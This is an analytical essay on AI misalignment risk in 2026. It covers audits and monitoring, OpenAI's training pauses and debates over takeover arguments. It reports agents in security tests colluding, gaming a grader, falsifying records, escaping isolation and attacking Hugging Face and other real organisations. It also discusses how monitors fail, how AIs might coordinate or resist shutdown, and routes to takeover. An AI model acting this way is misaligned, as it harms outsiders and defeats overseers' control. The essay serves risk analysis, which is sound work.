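AI is also speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's contribution. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that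 METR found most informative.

### What audits can find

Overseers can look for flaws by running an alignment audit, in which they test a model for signs that it isn't doing what they intend. They may put it in situations where it could gain by cheating, read the reasoning it writes before it acts, or examine activity inside its neural network. The last method is part of interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior.

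Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that developers who can't yet solve alignment could still catch a misaligned model and correct it. It compares them to a child bowling for the first time, who will almost certainly roll the ball into a gutter but will hit some pins if bumpers block most of the gutters.

Audits have found flaws. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be hiding its abilities. METR expected that extending the approach to much more capable models would take considerable work. In November 2026, OpenAI began giving outside auditors more access. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire will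 examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, as well as its safeguards and monitoring.

Testers who audit a model's behavior see only what it does during the audit. If a model misbehaves at random in one situation in 1,000, testers who try 3,000 situations have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but that chance falls to 0.3% if the model misbehaves in one situation in a million. A model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them could pass any number of tests. Anthropic's audit missed a flaw that contributed to one of the incidents of 2026, although newer models misbehaved less often when testers repeated the scenario.

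Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, but only if the model writes the plan down. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that written reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimize the chance that models would learn to lie in their reasoning.

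Detectors that examine a model's internal activity avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the model writes. They give overseers another way to discover a flaw, but their designers usually learn which activity to look for from existing models, so a detector that works on one generation may need retraining for the next.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice stopped some of its training in 2026 to strengthen its safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) gave two main reasons for the first pause: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

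The company also extended its monitoring to all training runs in which models used tools, some of which had not been covered before. Detectors now examined a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produced. They passed suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examined the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a flag. Staff were expected to stop the run if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

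A month later, a model in training got past OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. In its safety case for the run, a structured argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

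OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was training its most capable models without a live internet connection and had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to give the order, for which the August procedure allowed up to an hour.

In both failures, an AI found a way through before the overseers closed it, and the repairs made in August didn't prevent the failure in September. Moderates can point out that OpenAI noticed both failures, stopped work at considerable cost and improved its defenses, but it got another chance because the damage was limited.

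Most of the repairs were also to constraints. OpenAI did change its training to discourage deception and the exploitation of weak graders, but verifying that a cable is unplugged is easier than verifying that a model would no longer try to use it. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

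The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than a quarter of METR's doubling time. Even if they had stopped all progress at OpenAI, they would have given overseers only a little more time. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some advanced training, but Axios observed that neither company is stopping.

### The first critical try

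MIRI's researchers worry about the first AI that could take over the world if it tried. Its developers could not correct its goals after building it, and the fixes they made to weaker systems may not work on it.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, calls a try critical if failure would be unacceptable, but notes that this alone doesn't make it dangerous. The first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try because the drinker couldn't learn from the mistake if it contained deadly poison, but poison is very unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at something difficult the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by working on lower-stakes problems similar enough to teach them what they need. Carlsmith thinks the central worry is that developers can't do the same with AI.

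He ties the critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. People are protected until an AI has this advantage, because a takeover would fail, but from then on their safety depends on the AI's motives. They may not know when an AI gains the advantage, and each more powerful AI after that is another critical try.

The advantage need not belong to one AI. Carlsmith considers four cases:

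| Who could take over | Can people prevent this situation? |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Plausibly, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough to stop it |
| Several AIs that coordinate | This is harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Many AIs that seek power separately within a short time | This is harder still, because cutting off communication between them isn't enough |
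| Many AIs that seek power separately over a long time | This is easier than when they act close together, because people have time to correct each one |

For example, one AI might escape from a laboratory and start copying itself, and an unrelated AI might do the same in another country. If the second escape comes six months after the first, people may have regained control by then, but if it comes a few days later, they may still be dealing with the first. AIs could act at nearly the same time without agreeing to, because a war or another AI's rebellion might give them all a better chance of success.

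Under this analysis, the third premise depends less on a single moment, because repairs can continue for as long as no AI or group of AIs could take over. But the problem remains, since Carlsmith thinks some set of AIs will probably gain the ability to take over together if development continues unabated.

### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the writer Clara Collier argues that the claim that developers get only "one shot" depends on a sharp jump in capability. If AIs improve continuously, each generation resembles the previous one, so developers can learn from earlier failures and will have more than one try. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend the idea of a sudden jump, though their certainty depends on it.

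Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers discover too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Engineers would have learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft, but they would still have only one attempt. In his view, research on current models is useful but insufficient, because gradual progress gives people practice on easier problems but no experience with an AI that is strong enough to take over.

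Harms adds that weaker AIs may not reveal the relevant motives, because thinking about a takeover is useless to an AI that couldn't carry one out. The earlier off-switch calculation shows how gradual progress could then lead to a sudden change in behavior. An AI that cares only about its task will resist if its attempt is less likely to backfire than its overseers are to switch it off. If they have a 30% chance of switching it off, a model whose attempt would backfire 31% of the time cooperates, so overseers who study it see only good behavior. A slightly better successor, whose attempt would backfire 29% of the time, resists.

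An AI that waits to take over until it is likely to succeed must judge its chances accurately. If models often misjudge their chances by 20 percentage points, some will try much too early and fail, which would warn their overseers. The agents that got past OpenAI's barriers in 2026 were far from able to take over, so overseers are already getting warnings. But what overseers learn from a careless model may be less useful against a patient one.

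In the comments under Harms's reply, Clara Collier narrowed her claim. She thinks gradual progress gives people a good chance of safety, though not a guarantee, and that the book fails to rule this out. She would accept that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but the book claims that everyone will die. She also questions whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over, since that depends on the world's defenses as well as the AI's intelligence. Biological engineering, for example, might require many slow experiments. A wide range of AIs may surpass human experts but still be unable to defeat humanity.

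The commenters then disagreed about the book's fictional AI, Sable. Its developers let it think for 16 hours overnight, and it develops a new way of thinking that their monitoring tools can't follow. Collier considers this a sudden jump. One of her critics answered that Sable results from three technical advances, about as many as separated earlier generations of real models. Another commenter agreed with Collier that the story links a gain in ability to a sudden failure of monitoring, but argued that monitoring could fail without such a gain. For example, an overseer that doesn't understand sarcasm might follow a model's thoughts until the model learns to be sarcastic, and then misread them.

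Safety training has failed in this way before. According to the book, companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but users were still getting around this in 2024 by asking in Portuguese. The training had covered only part of what the models could already do, so they didn't need to become more intelligent for it to fail.

The argument therefore depends on a sudden drop in how well repairs carry over, which could happen without a sudden jump in capability, though a jump would make it more likely. The evidence that a jump is coming is mixed. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compares two Claude models released two and a half months apart, with estimated time horizons of about 5 and 12 hours. The plausible range for the second estimate is 5.3 to 66 hours, so the increase might be tiny or enormous. Davidson (2026), in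 *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but considers a resulting intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", partly because limited computing power may slow it down.

Suppose the risk in the race model starts at 10% and halves each generation, for a total of about 19%, but one critical try adds a separate risk. If that try has a 20% chance of failing, the total rises to 35%. A 50% chance raises it to 59%, and a 95% chance to 96%. The total is close to certainty only if the critical try is itself almost certain to fail. Harms gives good reasons to expect it to be riskier than earlier tries, but they don't establish a figure near 95%. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98% likely.

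### When AI helps the overseers

Overseers can also use AI to look for flaws. OpenAI wrote in August that it expected models to "soon drive most security work", including defense against other models. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) called the present a "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may be temporary. In another essay, Carlsmith emphasizes using AI to automate alignment research.

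If AI doubles the speed of both sides, overseers who were nine times as fast as the exploiter still lose 10% of the races. Speeding up both sides equally therefore doesn't reduce the risk if they start looking at the same time.

A head start helps the overseers much more. Suppose they have a 90% chance of finding a flaw before the AI gets access to the system, and the AI wins the race in 10% of the remaining cases. The AI then exploits the flaw first only 1% of the time. If both sides become twice as fast, the overseers miss the flaw during their head start only 1% of the time, and the AI's chance of winning falls to 0.1%. Testing barriers before a powerful model starts training is therefore more valuable than responding quickly afterwards. But the overseers have to test with an older model, and the newer one may find holes that the older one couldn't.

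AI may also be better at exploiting flaws than at judging whether another AI has the right goals. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check success automatically, and it is usually easy to check whether a break-in worked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Overseers can also use automatic checks to test a barrier, so AI may help them about as much as it helps an intruder. But to find flaws in an AI's goals, they need the kind of judgment in which models are still weak.

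Relying on AI defenders also brings back the risk that AIs will coordinate against people. If people need several powerful AIs to restrain one another, those AIs may together be able to take over. Their help makes people safer only if they don't all share the same goal flaw, or at least can't act on it together. It is doubtful that copies of one model, or models trained in similar ways, would meet either condition.

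## Does an exploited flaw stay local or become catastrophic?

Even if an AI exploits a flaw before its overseers repair it, the argument from search still depends on its fourth premise, that the result is a catastrophe. In the *SpecBench* experiments, an agent stored the expected test outputs in a 2,900-line table and produced a compiler that didn't work. That harm was local, meaning that it stayed within one task or organization and people could stop and repair it.

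Even a very long record of exploits that caused only local harm is weak evidence about more powerful systems. If today's models exploited a million flaws without causing a catastrophe, the next exploit by one of them would be very unlikely to cause one. Pessimists can accept this because they worry about AIs with far more power, but they need to explain how a flaw that now spoils a compiler would later kill everyone.

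### Imperfect and catastrophic misalignment

In a short review, the philosopher Will MacAskill says he thinks the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares blurs the distinction between imperfectly aligned AIs, which don't always do what people want, and catastrophically misaligned AIs, which would try to take over. He sees plenty of evidence that AIs will be imperfectly aligned, but not much that they will attempt a takeover. He also objects to reasoning from what most possible goals are like. He compares it to judging whether someone aiming a gun will hit the target from the fact that most directions they could fire in would miss.

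MacAskill argues that even an AI with a completely wrong goal might not rebel. He imagines a superintelligence that values only paperclips but is averse to risk, so it prefers a guaranteed amount of resources to an even chance of double or nothing. It might accept a steady salary from humans instead of gambling on a takeover. If it valued a share *x* of the world's resources at *x*^0.1, a guaranteed 1% would be worth 63% as much to it as all of them. It would then rebel only if its chance of success were above 63%. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would rebel at any chance above 1%.

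In a published reply, Rob Bensinger of MIRI agrees that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, but argues that AIs find new options as they become more capable. Today's chatbots behave well enough to keep their users, but a superintelligence would have to behave well in situations that nobody anticipated or trained it for. Bensinger expects its goals to be a mess of partly conflicting drives that happened to produce good behavior in training, and he doubts that they would keep doing so as its options widened.

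He also doubts that a cautious AI would be content with a salary, because cooperating is risky too. Humans might build a less cautious AI that threatens the first one. If the AI in the example thought it had only a 50% chance of being paid, it would rebel once its chance of success reached 32%, rather than 63%. One of MacAskill's co-authors accepts that risk aversion helps only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, but thinks this could be true of moderately powerful AIs. Those AIs might do enough safety research to prevent more dangerous ones from being built.

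MacAskill answered that Bensinger was wrong to think he wasn't worried. He puts the risk from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on the definition, and wants governments to have the option of slowing development. But he thought nothing in Bensinger's reply showed that a takeover is overwhelmingly likely. Bensinger had said that MIRI considers current safety work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that the work is insufficient, when it could include help from AIs of roughly human ability and extra time gained by controlling those AIs or making deals with them.

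Bensinger's point about new options is a good reason not to extrapolate from polite chatbots. It explains how an imperfect AI could become catastrophic, but not how often that would happen. Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who replied to Collier, used to think that any imperfectly aligned AI with a real opportunity to disempower people would cause a catastrophe. After reading MacAskill's review, he now thinks an AI that is close enough to corrigible might leave the opportunity alone, though he doubts that companies are careful enough to build one. Carlsmith is also more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with strange drives might refuse to seize power, but he calls relying on this "extremely dangerous".

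Katja Grace questions whether small differences in values matter as much as pessimists think. People disagree about values too, so "human values" are better pictured as a region than a point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a future it shaped might be no worse than one shaped by somebody else's values. This is reassuring only if the difference stays small for every outcome the AI could bring about. The theorems on fragile value also cover goals that match ours almost everywhere but rank one terrible outcome highest.

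### Would a misaligned AI win?

An AI that tries to take over can still fail. Kraus argues that intelligence isn't the same as power, and treats the book's story about an AI, Sable, as a list of chances to stop it. Sable steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Tighter security at the AI company and the laboratories would make each step harder. Cheap language models could also read an AI's memories, outputs and emails continuously, which would make it difficult for the AI to plot while doing its assigned work.

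Kraus also doubts that the rest of the world would be as passive as it is in the story, where Sable's developers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus finds this unrealistic today, and even less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 lend this some support. Bensinger is more pessimistic, because people spent years debating whether a superintelligence could escape from a sealed computer, and then companies rushed to connect their strongest models to the internet.

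The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the book's story depends on many unlikely events, so its probability must be tiny. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that the AI doesn't need every step to succeed, because it can prepare backup plans and try several routes. The reply is right about the story's structure. As with the 20 weaknesses in an AI's safeguards, if the AI had 20 independent routes to power, each with a 10% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would work.

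This calculation assumes that failed attempts cost the AI nothing. If each failure gave people a 50% chance of shutting it down for good, its overall chance of success would be at most

0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%.

A superintelligence might hide its failures or choose much better routes, which would raise this figure. It might not have to fight, since *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says people will probably put such an AI in charge themselves. The same article argues that a large chance of the AI winning is reason enough not to build it. That is a strong policy argument, but it neither requires nor supports near-certainty.

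Other AIs could help prevent a takeover or join it. Kraus thinks billions of capable AI agents may exist by the time a superintelligence does, and that many of them might resist a takeover by any single system. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people won't be able to steer those agents either, so the agents may cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Kraus replies that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. Imperfect alignment is a less reliable safeguard if the agents are copies of one model and share the flaw in its goals.

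### How harmless failures add up

A single minor flaw can lead to a serious result. Arbital borrows an example from computer security. Companies used to send automatic emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com when they didn't want replies. They didn't own the domain, but this seemed harmless because replies would go nowhere. Then an outsider registered the domain and began receiving everything sent to it. When a company's email went to a wrong address, the mail system returned it to the supposed sender, sometimes with a copy of the original message. The outsider received bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

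None of the parts would have caused the leak alone. The false address leaked nothing until someone registered the domain, and the returned messages mattered only because they included copies of the originals. The companies could have prevented the leak by working out what might be sent to the address, or by treating the use of a domain they didn't control as bad practice, even without seeing how it could hurt them. The second method is safer because it works against an attacker who is cleverer than the defender. OpenBSD's developers follow a similar rule and treat every bug that crashes the system as a security flaw, however obscure it is.

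An AI's safeguards could fail in the same way. Suppose one agent can leave notes for other agents. A monitor skips the notes because text can't do anything by itself, and a second agent treats any instruction in them as an approved task. The first agent can then get the second to carry out commands that the monitor hasn't checked, even though an inspector might have rated each of the three weaknesses as minor.

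Inspectors who rate flaws one at a time will miss such combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of flaws. Twenty flaws can form 1,140 groups of three, while 100 flaws can form 161,700. If one group in 10,000 were dangerous, a system with 20 flaws would have about 0.1 dangerous groups on average, and a system with 100 flaws would have about 16. A stronger optimizer has an advantage because it can examine more combinations and plan further ahead.

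This is the pessimists' best mechanism for turning small flaws into large harm, but it has limits. The security writer quoted by Arbital says that not all harmless failures lead to serious trouble, and the leak from donotreply.com was local. The mechanism also works only if something is looking for a useful combination of failures. Yudkowsky gives a separate reason to take odd failures seriously. A strange case that breaks a design may reveal that the whole design is wrong. If so, patching that case would leave the real flaw in place.

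### Five tests of severity

A flaw's size is therefore a poor guide to the harm it can do. Two hypothetical AI agents could share the flaw of doing what raises their score, instead of what their overseers intended, in one task out of 100. One agent writes software and the other runs a company's AI research.

| Question | Coding agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| How much authority does it have? | It can edit one program | It chooses experiments, spends the computing budget and trains new models |
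| Can people undo the damage? | Yes, by restoring an earlier version | Only partly, because new models may inherit the flaw |
| How many copies share the flaw? | Thousands, at many companies | A few hundred, at one company |
| What does it gain from an exploit? | A better score | A better score, a larger budget and more influence over later tests |
| Would anyone notice? | Users would report the faults | Perhaps not, because it writes the reports its managers read |

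The coding agent does worse on one test because it has more copies. If 10,000 copies each complete one task a day, they produce about 100 faulty programs a day. That could be expensive, and it would be dangerous if the programs controlled hospital equipment or power stations. But most of the faults would be unrelated, and causing one fault wouldn't help the agent cause the next.

What an exploit brings the agent matters most, because more power can lead to more exploits. Let *r* be the average number of further exploits that each exploit makes possible. If *r* is below 1, a single exploit leads to an average total of

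1 / (1 − *r*),

including the first. The total is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the average grows until something stops it. At *r* = 1.1, one exploit leads to about 117 new ones in the fiftieth round, whereas at *r* = 0.9 the process has almost certainly died out by then. The book's comparison with nuclear reactors, as Kraus describes it, makes a similar point. Once a reaction starts to amplify itself, it can escalate faster than people can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow.

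The coding agent's *r* is close to zero. The research agent's *r* could be above 1 if it used a misleading result to get a larger budget, then used the budget to train models that graded its work more leniently. Its managers could lower *r* by having someone else control the budget and write the tests, even if they never found the original flaw. Checking a sample of its experiments themselves would also help, because people who notice an exploit can stop it from leading to more.

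Even if the research agent gained control of the whole company, it would still have to get past governments, other companies and their AIs to cause a catastrophe. But it would be much closer to causing one than the coding agent, even though their flaws are the same size.

### The doomed climber

If failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, a safeguard that only delays the first failure could do more harm than good. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne develop this into an argument against safety measures in general. They present it as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion.

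Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Without it she will break a few bones, and with it she may die, so a decent bystander should refuse. The same reasoning applied to AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point.
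2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect the results to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

A "failure" here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The second and third premises are only about what we should expect, so the argument allows for some lucky exceptions. It doesn't apply to sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

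Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. *Optimists* reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires much finer control than causing damage does. For example, a bullseye that covers a tenth of a target may be more than ten times as hard to hit as the target itself. Even if AI improved safety as fast as it increased the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a catastrophe.

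A powerful system could do a great deal of damage without fine control, even by acting at random. It is less clear that it could cause a catastrophe that way. Taking permanent control of a world full of people trying to prevent it might require considerable precision, so it matters whether a misaligned AI would win such a conflict.

*Mitigation* rejects the second premise and tries to limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary mitigation can be valuable, but they argue that some harm can't be undone and that mitigation may make the time of failure less predictable. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If failure is instead equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the average damage rises to (25 + 225)/2 = 125 units. They concede that some measures both prevent failure and limit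 its damage, like handles fixed to a rock that make the climb easier and that a climber can grab as she falls.

*Holism* is the objection that we shouldn't look only at the first failure. People might learn from a serious failure, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. In a third version, a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack larger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning applies again to every later climb, that the benefits are speculative, and that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters are unavoidable.

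I would put the main difficulty in terms of what happens after an early fall.

The argument favors refusing the chalk only if a fall from low down would end the climb or teach the climber enough to prevent a worse fall later. If she goes straight back up, refusing it may just mean that she breaks a leg first and still has the worse fall later.

Let *s* be the chance that an early, limited AI failure would prevent the catastrophic one, by persuading people to stop or to repair the underlying flaw. Let *q* be the chance that the safety measure would prevent it instead. If the early failure does damage E and the catastrophe does damage L, the measure is worthwhile when

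*q* + E/L > *s*.

If the early failure kills 10,000 people and the catastrophe kills 8 billion, E/L is about one in a million, so the choice depends almost entirely on whether *q* is larger than *s*. A filter that hides a model's bad behavior without changing its goals is like the chalk. It has a very low *q*, and it may also remove the warning that would have made people act. A measure that corrects the goal, or limits what the AI can do if the goal is wrong, has a higher *q* and is more like the handles.

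## Applying the steps to three incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, overseers got several early, limited failures to learn from. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each reported that AI agents had attacked real people or organizations during security tests. In each test, an agent had to break into a practice target and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The testers had switched off the filters that normally stop models from hacking, to measure what the models could do. The agents therefore needed no goal flaw to start hacking, but their attacks on outsiders still need explaining.

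### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorized way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

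The agents exploited flaws in both their isolation and the test. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym can't be broken into in the way the task requires. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these unsolvable tasks. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by just submitting the answer. Instead, they spent days trying to get past the check they expected.

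This mistake led to the attack, because the agents hoped that private data on Hugging Face would show them how the grader worked. Like the first boy in Turner's example, they studied their judge instead of doing the work. Hundreds of them joined projects to substitute easier targets, mislead the grader or falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries, though the falsifications they found were small and obvious trials. Something was almost certainly searching for flaws in this case.

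But the agents didn't behave like simple score-seekers. Some ran experiments that could help only other agents and might ruin their own task. Others recruited agents with little computing budget left to volunteer for such experiments, and pressed them to carry them out. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this.

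The agents also hid evidence, and some gave up their own chances to help the group. Both are strong signs of an opponent, but the group was still trying to pass the test. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wrote about altering their records were always trying to fool the automated grader, not people.

The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Even so, of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% soon joined. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another, which had found the login credentials that helped start the attack, vetoed a plan to manipulate people. Agents that knew about the flaw therefore didn't always exploit it, but these refusals did little to protect Hugging Face because hundreds of other agents had the same opportunity.

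OpenAI had a warning before the attack, when the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. After an investigation, OpenAI fixed a flaw that had given agents administrator access to an internal system. It also wiped the messages agents had left there and approved a restart on July 7, but agents were communicating again the next day. The repair stopped one route but not its close variants, as happened with the retrained Go programs.

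The attack slowed on July 12, when many agents stopped at the same moment for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. By then the agents had reached some of its private records and code, and each gain in access had helped them get more. They still hadn't found a general way to fool the grader. The damage was local in the sense that people could stop it, but OpenAI has said agents kept compromising its systems after July 13.

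Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives the pessimistic reading in the essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of reward hacking was a single agent editing a test or reading an answer file. Compared with that, Cotra feels this incident is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep an unauthorized operation running secretly inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its AI development. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra thinks they easily could have, so the next group may give no clear warning.

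One commenter on the essay suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. Another commenter doubts that most routes to a takeover will be open within six months. A third understands Cotra to be predicting only the first step by then, not the takeover itself.

The simpler explanation fits the motives in the transcripts better, but it isn't very reassuring. An agent that falsifies records because doing so helps with a task has the same reason to deceive people whenever that would help. Cotra's 50% is an impression of how far behavior has moved, not a probability of takeover. It is also based on using one large jump in six months to predict the next.

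An experiment by Anthropic suggests that training affects whether a model will carry out such an attack. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company tested models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This supports the moderates' view that developers can prevent such behavior by fixing what they reward, and also the pessimists' view that cheating on tests can lead to worse behavior.

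The METR investigation had limits that affect this dispute. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of July 7 to 13. Their agreement excluded questions about how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they describe.

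The investigators also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though copies of that model had taken part. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, but that account matters most for choosing between the two readings.

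### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's agents had to find a way onto the internet, while Anthropic's models were already connected. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic stressed that its models had not used a previously unknown software flaw to get online. Its test instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved.

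Anthropic found four incidents, which together covered seven test runs:

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it explained its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The internet was a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated organization's system | The internet was a simulation, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
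| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target, and copied its users' data | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's information | The machine was part of the exercise |

In July, when Anthropic knew of only the first three incidents, it said they were closer to operational failures. It explained that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they said. It now identified two alignment flaws as well as the open connection. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency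 to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

The case for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers showed each piece of evidence from its run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% as coming from real systems. It treated the security companies that installed its software as scripted characters in the exercise.

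Researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model described it as real, or at least hedged, rose from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. A direct statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, but it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

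The other models were easier to stop. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. When researchers gave the internal research model a permitted way to give up, it abandoned the task in every replay soon after it lost its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test kept it going.

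These results suggest that the models were trying to finish their task rather than defeat their overseers. A working exit might have prevented some of the attacks. But luck may explain why the internal research model stopped when it recognized a real company, because it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

Nobody caught the incidents quickly. The earliest happened in January, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Axios reports that two of the affected organizations learned of the activity only when Anthropic told them. Audits before the models' release had given no sign of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules.

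Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practiced on tasks that taught it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. The company now considers leaving out the practice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior, although it hasn't found a single root cause. The developers were themselves selecting for a proxy, usability, which made a flaw in the released model more likely.

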